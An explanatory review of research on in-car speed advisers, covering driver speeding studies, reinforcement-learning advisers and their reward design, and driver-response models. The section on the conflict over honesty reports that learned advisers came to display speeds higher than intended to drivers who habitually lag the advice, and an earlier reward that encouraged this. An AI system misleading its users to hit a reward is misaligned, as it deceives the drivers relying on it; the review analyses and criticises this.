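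Reagan and Bliss (2013) report in *Perceived mental workload, trust, and acceptance* that the bonus made driving feel more mentally demanding, rushed, effortful and frustrating for the same drivers, though not extremely so. The drivers still rated the bonus system favourably, and they were generally positive about the warning, apart from its sound. Having the warning as well as the bonus did not make watching their speed any less work.

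Drivers with the bonus also trusted the warning less, rating its trustworthiness 6.8 out of 10, compared with 8.4 among those without the bonus. The difference (p = 0.02) missed the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01. One possible reason is that a mistake about the speed limit matters more when it can cost the driver money. The drivers who slowed down most were more frustrated and trusted the warning less, so keeping to the limit did not require low frustration or high trust.

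### Showing drivers their own speeding

Another way to find out whether people notice their speed is to show them how they drove. In *Why were you speeding?* (Picco, Stuiver and colleagues, 2025), 25 drivers with an average age of 26 used a windscreen camera to record the road and their speed during one of their usual trips. Almost all of them came back two or three days later to watch five to eight short clips with a researcher and explain their speed. The car was above the speed limit in 105 of the 148 clips.

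The drivers were surprised by their own speed in only 14 clips (9%), and only by a small margin. Two of the 25 said watching the clips had made them more aware of driving too fast, while most of the others said they already knew.

The drivers gave 287 reasons for their speed. In 13, they said it was unintentional, and in 10, they said they didn't know the limit or had it wrong. In the 48 clips where the car was more than 10 km/h over the limit, the most common reason was that they usually drove that way (21 clips), followed by feeling safe (14). In seven of these clips, drivers explained why they had not gone even faster.

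Picco and colleagues conclude that most drivers know roughly how fast they are going, so information alone is unlikely to change much. They also cite earlier research in which the effects of feedback faded after a few months. The Michigan results also suggest that information alone has a limited effect, since paying drivers did far more than warning them.

Still, recognising a speed on video is easier than noticing it at the time. A driver who says "that's how I always drive" may not have looked at the speedometer. Some may also have made up their reasons afterwards, as Picco and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers picked clips with speeding or unusual speeds, so the percentages don't show how often people speed by accident. Because the drivers recorded their usual trips, the study may have missed mistakes that people make on unfamiliar roads.

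Most drivers were open to feedback, especially facts about their habits that they did not already know. Some disliked the idea of an app telling them what to do, much like the drivers who drove best with instructions but preferred to see a number. One driver wanted an alarm to warn them when they were speeding without noticing, and others suggested that it react only to extreme speeding.

A larger American study also found that drivers see speeding as a matter of judgement. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes towards Speeding* (2026) combines focus groups with a national survey of licensed drivers. Most drivers acknowledged that excessive speed makes crashes more likely and more severe, but many also considered the speed of other traffic, the state of the road, their own skill and what their car could do.

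Drivers speed for different reasons, and one person's reasons may vary from day to day. *Motivations for Speeding*, a study by the US road safety agency NHTSA, matched recordings of drivers' speed and position with the posted limits and found signs of four patterns: occasional speeding that may be unintentional, speeding on particular trips, a little speeding on many trips, and habitual speeding. A warning is best suited to occasional speeding.

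## Can a system learn to give each driver better advice?

Two drivers may respond differently to the same advice. One may slow down at once, while the other waits a few seconds and then settles 5 mph above the advised speed. Hasan and colleagues trained two of their three advisers to allow for such differences, and tested all three with human drivers. People drove faster with those two than with the basic adviser, but inferring each driver's habits added little.

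### How the advisers learned

All three types came from reinforcement learning, in which a program gradually shifts towards the actions that produce the highest score, or reward. The result depends heavily on what the designers choose to reward.

The base policy picks one speed for each hold time. Its reward was the car's own speed, and in training the simulated driver matched the advice exactly and immediately.

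Under this reward, a car can score well for a while by racing up behind the car ahead, even though it then has to brake and may start a new wave. Hasan and colleagues say that the reward leads to tailgating unless the designer caps the advised speed near the best speed for that road. The reward also doesn't discourage large jumps in the advised speed.

The next policy keeps the base policy and learns to add a correction to it:

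displayed advice = base advice + correction

The correction is a whole number from −10 to +10 m/s. If the base policy picks 6 m/s and the correction is +2, the driver sees 8 m/s. Hasan and colleagues used a correction because policies trained from scratch caused collisions early in training and took days longer to train. However, the corrected advice keeps some of the base policy's faults, including occasional jumps.

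The correction had a new reward, which counts all 40 cars on the ring:

*R* = average of (*vᵢ* − *hᵢ*) over all cars − 0.5 × |*a*(*t*) − *a*(*t* − δ)|

Here *vᵢ* is the speed of car *i* in m/s, *hᵢ* is its distance to the car ahead, *a* is the advice and δ is the hold time. The reward rises when all the cars go faster and falls when the advice jumps. A jump of 10 m/s costs 5 points, as much as slowing every car on the ring by 5 m/s. (The published formula has a plus sign before the last term, which would reward big jumps. The paper's explanation says the term favours small changes, so the plus is probably a misprint.)

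Hasan and colleagues included the distances to discourage tailgating. But if *h* is a distance, as it is elsewhere in the paper, the term has no such effect on this road. The 40 gaps on a closed ring always add up to the same length, so the average stays at about 11 metres however anyone drives. If the new reward reduced tailgating, it probably did so by counting every car's speed instead of just one.

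The personalised policy also adds a correction, but it uses an estimate of the driver's habits from a pair of neural networks called a variational autoencoder. One network compresses a stretch of recent driving into two numbers, and the other is trained to reconstruct the driving from those numbers alone. If the reconstruction is good, the numbers must capture something about how the person drives, and nobody has to label drivers as fast or slow. Hasan and colleagues trained one pair to capture reaction time and another to capture the habit of driving above or below the advised speed. On the road, only the compressing networks run, and the policy uses their output.

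### A simulated driver who disobeys

To train the corrections, Hasan and colleagues needed a simulated driver who follows advice imperfectly. Their model is:

followed speed at time *t* = advice at time (*t* − σ) + *m* + *k*

- σ is the reaction time, from 2 to 6 seconds.
- *m* is a deliberate offset, from −7.5 to +7.5 m/s in steps of 2.5.
- *k* is random variation with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, because nobody can hold a speed perfectly.

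Suppose the display shows 8 m/s (18 mph) to a driver with a reaction time of 3 seconds and an offset of −2.5 m/s. The driver doesn't respond for 3 seconds, then aims for 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 m/s (12 mph) and, with the random variation, stays between about 3.5 and 7.5 m/s for 95% of the time. To get this driver to drive at 8 m/s, the display has to show 10.5 m/s.

A long reaction time causes a different problem. If a driver takes 6 seconds to react and each piece of advice lasts 5 seconds, the driver is always following advice that is no longer on the display.

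Offsets above and below the advice don't cancel out. Suppose the display always shows 8.65 m/s, the best steady speed for the ring. Drivers with offsets of −2.5, −5 and −7.5 m/s drive at 6.15, 3.65 and 1.15 m/s, and hold up everyone behind them. Drivers with positive offsets soon catch up with the car ahead, so they can't average much more than 8.65 m/s. If all seven offsets are equally common, the average speed is (1.15 + 3.65 + 6.15 + 4 × 8.65) / 7 = 6.5 m/s. In the simulation, this constant advice produced an average of 6.54 m/s.

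The corrections therefore helped most when the simulated driver went slower than advised. With an offset of −7.5 m/s and a 10-second hold, the car averaged 1.3 m/s under the base policy, 5.6 m/s with the plain correction and 6.6 m/s with the personalised one. When drivers went faster than advised, the three policies performed about equally well.

Hasan and colleagues also trained a correction that received the simulated driver's true reaction time and offset. It did no better overall than the plain correction, which received neither, even though the extra information should have made it the best of all. One likely reason is that the plain correction already uses the car's actual speed, which shows when a driver is going too slowly.

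### What happened with human drivers

Hasan and colleagues then tested the same advisers with the 16 human drivers. They scored the advisers by the driver's average speed minus the base-10 logarithm of the standard deviation of that speed. A higher score is better. The table shows the average score, with the average speed in brackets.

| Hold time | Base policy | Plain correction | Personalised correction |
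|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5.99 (6.33 m/s) | 7.03 (7.31 m/s) | 6.23 (6.52 m/s) |
| 7 s | 5.34 (5.55 m/s) | 6.56 (6.88 m/s) | 6.46 (6.72 m/s) |
| 10 s | 4.82 (5.01 m/s) | 6.62 (6.75 m/s) | 6.79 (7.05 m/s) |

The better of the two corrections beat the base policy by 17% at 5 seconds, 23% at 7 seconds and about 40% at 10 seconds. These differences are too large to be chance variation among the drivers.

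The score is mostly a measure of speed, though. If the standard deviation of speed doubles from 1 to 2 m/s, the score falls by only 0.3, the same as if the driver had gone 0.3 m/s slower. With a 7-second hold, people drove faster with either correction than with the base policy, but their speed also varied more. The score covers only the participant's own car, but that is a reasonable guide to the rest of the traffic on a single-lane ring, where nobody can overtake.

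The gain was largest at 10 seconds mainly because the base policy did so badly there. Its score fell by more than a point between the 5-second and 10-second holds, while the best correction's score fell by only about a quarter of a point. The corrections improved on a poor base policy, but drivers had no full trial without advice or with constant advice of 8.65 m/s. The results therefore don't show how much the corrections improved on ordinary driving or on a simple fixed speed.

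Personalisation beat the plain correction only at 10 seconds, by 0.17 points. By a rough calculation, that is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. At 5 seconds the plain correction was ahead by 0.80 points, about three standard errors, and the personalised version was only 4% better than the base policy.

Even the clear difference at 5 seconds may be weak evidence about personalisation in general. Hasan and colleagues trained five policies of each type for each hold time and tested only the best of the five. Each figure in the table therefore describes one policy, and another round of training might have changed which type did better.

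The corrected policies moved traffic best, but the base policy had the lowest workload score on the questionnaires at every hold time. The corrected policies had better usability scores only at the 10-second hold. In the interviews, however, drivers preferred the corrected advice. The interviews and the traffic results appear to come from the same 16 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence that the corrections work.

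Hasan and colleagues see the results as a sign that their driver model prepared the policies for real people. The model may have helped, but they changed the reward at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Their pilot test is also a reason to be cautious about simulation. In simulated traffic, the policies capped at 10 m/s kept a steadier speed than the ones used in the main study, but they failed with human drivers.

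The model gives each driver a fixed offset, but people's offsets can change with the advice. Drivers in the study sometimes went faster than advice they found too slow, and all of them ignored advice they found too fast. Someone who wants to drive at 12 m/s may have a positive offset when the advice is 8 m/s and a negative one when it is 20 m/s, but the model treats these as two different drivers.

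The estimate of a driver's habits can also reflect traffic rather than those habits, because a driver stuck behind a slow car looks much like one who chooses to go slowly. In one trial, the personalised policy's estimate suggested a large negative offset at first, then a smaller one as the driver got closer to the best speed for the ring.

### Two conflicts between drivers and traffic

Hasan and colleagues' traffic results and interviews together suggest two conflicts that better training alone may not resolve. The researchers tested neither conflict, so the discussion below is analysis.

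One conflict is over speed. Drivers wanted to do 25 to 35 mph, but the ring was so crowded that traffic flowed best at 8.65 m/s (19 mph). With an average gap of 11 metres, a driver is 1.3 seconds behind the car ahead at 19 mph, but only 0.8 seconds behind at 30 mph. The drivers' preferences would have been reasonable on a less crowded road. With 25 cars on the ring instead of 40, the average gap would be about 21 metres, and everyone could do 30 mph with a headway of 1.5 seconds.

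Personalisation cannot give such drivers the speed they want, because cars in a single lane have to share roughly the same average speed. When drivers in the interviews asked for advice that suited them, they meant speeds and gaps they found comfortable. The personalised policy instead estimates how a driver departs from the advice and uses that estimate to bring the car closer to the speed that suits the traffic.

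Other preferences are probably easier to satisfy. For each driver, a designer could adapt the hold time, the size of each change or the width of the green band, and still aim for about 19 mph.

The other conflict is over honesty. In the simulation, both corrections learned to show higher speeds to a driver who habitually drove 2.5 m/s below the advice. *PeRP* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier personalised adviser, tested only in simulation, whose reward directly encouraged this. The reward was the driver's speed minus the difference between that speed and the base policy's advice. If the base policy picks 8 m/s and the adviser displays it, this driver does 5.5 m/s and the reward is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3. If the adviser displays 10.5 m/s instead, the driver does 8 m/s and the reward is 8 − 0 = 8.

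The display then no longer shows the speed that the advice is meant to produce. Drivers in the interviews resented such indirect advice, and Hasan and colleagues recommended against it.

The display adds to the problem. If it shows 10.5 m/s, the green band runs from 9.5 to 11.5 m/s, so a driver going 8 m/s, exactly the speed the traffic needs, doesn't see green.

Raising the advice also works only as long as the driver's habit stays the same. Suppose a driver notices that the advised speeds are always too high and starts to drive 5 m/s below them. The display then has to show 13 m/s to get the driver to go 8 m/s, which gives the driver even more reason to discount it. If the driver instead starts to trust the adviser and follows it exactly, the car travels at 10.5 m/s until the policy adjusts. Drivers watch for such patterns, and one participant was already trying to predict the next advised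 speed.

Drivers might not mind a small, steady exaggeration. They complained about advice that swung widely, which made it obvious that the displayed speed was not the real target. They also preferred the corrected policies, which can exaggerate in this way. But nobody told them that the advice might be higher than the speed it was meant to produce, or asked what they thought of that.

A system can allow for slow reactions without misleading anyone, by showing the right speed a few seconds earlier. Drivers who understand the advice but choose a different speed are harder to deal with. Explaining why the advised speed would help might change their minds, and the system could still display the correct speed.

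### Predicting a driver's response

Hasan and colleagues chose the reaction times and offsets of their simulated drivers. *Modeling Driver Behavior in Speed Advisory Systems* (Ozkan, Chrstos and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a model fitted to recordings of real people. Eighteen drivers at Ohio State University followed speed advice along a 7.4 km simulated city route. The advice came from an optimiser that balanced fuel use against travel time, and a display showed whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed.

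The model predicts the car's next speed, and the force pushing it along, from their current values and the advised speed. Drivers' responses aren't proportional to the advice, so the model also includes squares, cubes and products of the current values. The prediction is a weighted sum of all these terms, so ordinary regression, a standard statistical method, can find the weights.

If a driver becomes tired or distracted, the model's old weights no longer fit. Ozkan and colleagues had the model compare its predictions with the driver's actual behaviour every second and adjust the weights. Recent behaviour counts most. With their settings, an observation from ten updates ago counts about a third as much as a new one.

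Updating reduced the typical error in predicted speed by 17% to 49%. The error fell from 7.2 to 3.7 mph for predictions 5 seconds ahead, and from 12.6 to 10.5 mph for those 50 seconds ahead. Each update took a few hundredths of a second, compared with more than 4 seconds to refit the whole model, so a car could make these updates during a drive.

These figures come from less than two minutes of one person's trip. Ozkan and colleagues chose that stretch because the original model's error was largest there. The error may have been large because the driver had stopped paying attention to the advice. Updating the model would probably help less on an ordinary stretch. The researchers also did not compare the model with a simple forecast, such as assuming the driver keeps the same speed.

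Even after updating, the model's 5-second error was larger than the 2.2 mph that Hasan and colleagues' green band allowed on either side of the target. The model also only predicts what a driver will do. Ozkan and colleagues have left using it to choose personalised advice for future work.

### Planning for advice that drivers ignore

An adviser can also prepare for disobedience by choosing advice that does little harm if the driver ignores the next message. Sun, Bang and Malikopoulos (2025), in *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a lane-change adviser to do this in simulation. It keeps count of how often the driver has followed its advice, and uses that share, θ, to judge where each action is likely to lead:

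value of an action = reward now + 0.95 × [θ × value if the driver follows the next advice + (1 − θ) × value if the driver does not]

Suppose moving to lane A is worth 10 points later if the driver obeys the next message, but nothing if the driver ignores it. Lane B is worth 7 points if the driver obeys and 5 if not. An adviser that assumes obedience picks A. If the driver obeys half the time, A averages 5 points and B averages 6, so B is better. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the adviser moves the car further from a congested lane in case the driver later drifts towards it.

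In a simulation of a 300-metre stretch of city freeway, the driver followed half of the recommendations. The trip took 38.83 seconds without advice, 35.05 seconds with an ordinary learned adviser and 34.65 seconds with one that allowed for the driver ignoring some advice. The ordinary adviser shortened the trip by about 10%, and allowing for ignored advice cut only about another 1%.

Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on route advice in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, again only in simulation. Their program learned from past trips which drivers were likely to take which recommended routes. It predicted compliance correctly 86% of the time, but travel time was only 0.2% shorter than when the program assumed everyone would follow its advice. The researchers expect a larger benefit on more complicated road networks and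 with more varied drivers.

Neither result is much evidence of how well the approach would work for speed advice. The simulated driver on Sun and colleagues' freeway ignored advice at random, however good it was. Real drivers are more likely to follow advice that makes sense to them. On Dutch motorways, for instance, drivers who were already going slowly were far more likely to obey a lower limit. A system could therefore gain more by giving advice that drivers will believe than by planning for a fixed rate of disobedience.

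### Learning from a driver's corrections

Personalisation has worked better in cars that control their own speed. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested such a system with 43 people in a Porsche simulator. The system is a form of cruise control that uses a map to slow the car for bends and lower speed limits. Drivers can correct it by pressing a pedal or changing the set speed. The standard version does not store these corrections, but the learning version uses them the next time the car reaches the same place.

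People tend to react late and then overdo it, so the system adjusts a driver's pedal corrections before using them on later trips. It first moves the start of the correction back along the road by half the correction's length, or by 3 seconds of driving if that is less. If a driver presses the accelerator from 100 to 200 metres along a road, the new speed profile starts to change at 50 metres. The system then averages the driver's speed and its own. If it was doing 80 km/h and the driver wanted 90, it does about 85 on the next trip, and about 87.5 on the trip after that if the driver corrects it to 90 again. Changes to the set speed carry over in full.

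Everyone drove a winding 4.5 km country road several times, first with the standard version and then with the learning one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 34 of the 43 preferred the learning version. Drivers' corrections were in effect for 55% of the driving time with the standard version, while new corrections were in effect for only 23% with the learning version.

The fixed order may have exaggerated the improvement, since drivers knew the road and the simulator better by the time they tried the learning version. Schwager and colleagues also recruited in-house, and the participants were regular users of driver assistance who knew that the systems would adapt in some way. Still, 40 of the 43 rated the learning version's choice of speeds higher.

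The most common complaint was that the system gave no reason for its speed. The dashboard could show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something the driver had done on an earlier trip. Several people preferred the learning version's speeds but were more satisfied with the standard version overall, mainly for this reason. The system also learned from accidental corrections, which drivers found irritating and hard to undo.

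Cruise control can learn from corrections because its main purpose is to drive the way its owner likes, though it may learn to break the speed limit if the owner often does. But if an adviser meant to prevent jams treated every departure from its advice as a correction, its advice would drift towards the 25 to 35 mph that drivers wanted in Hasan and colleagues' study, even though traffic on the ring flowed best at 19 mph.
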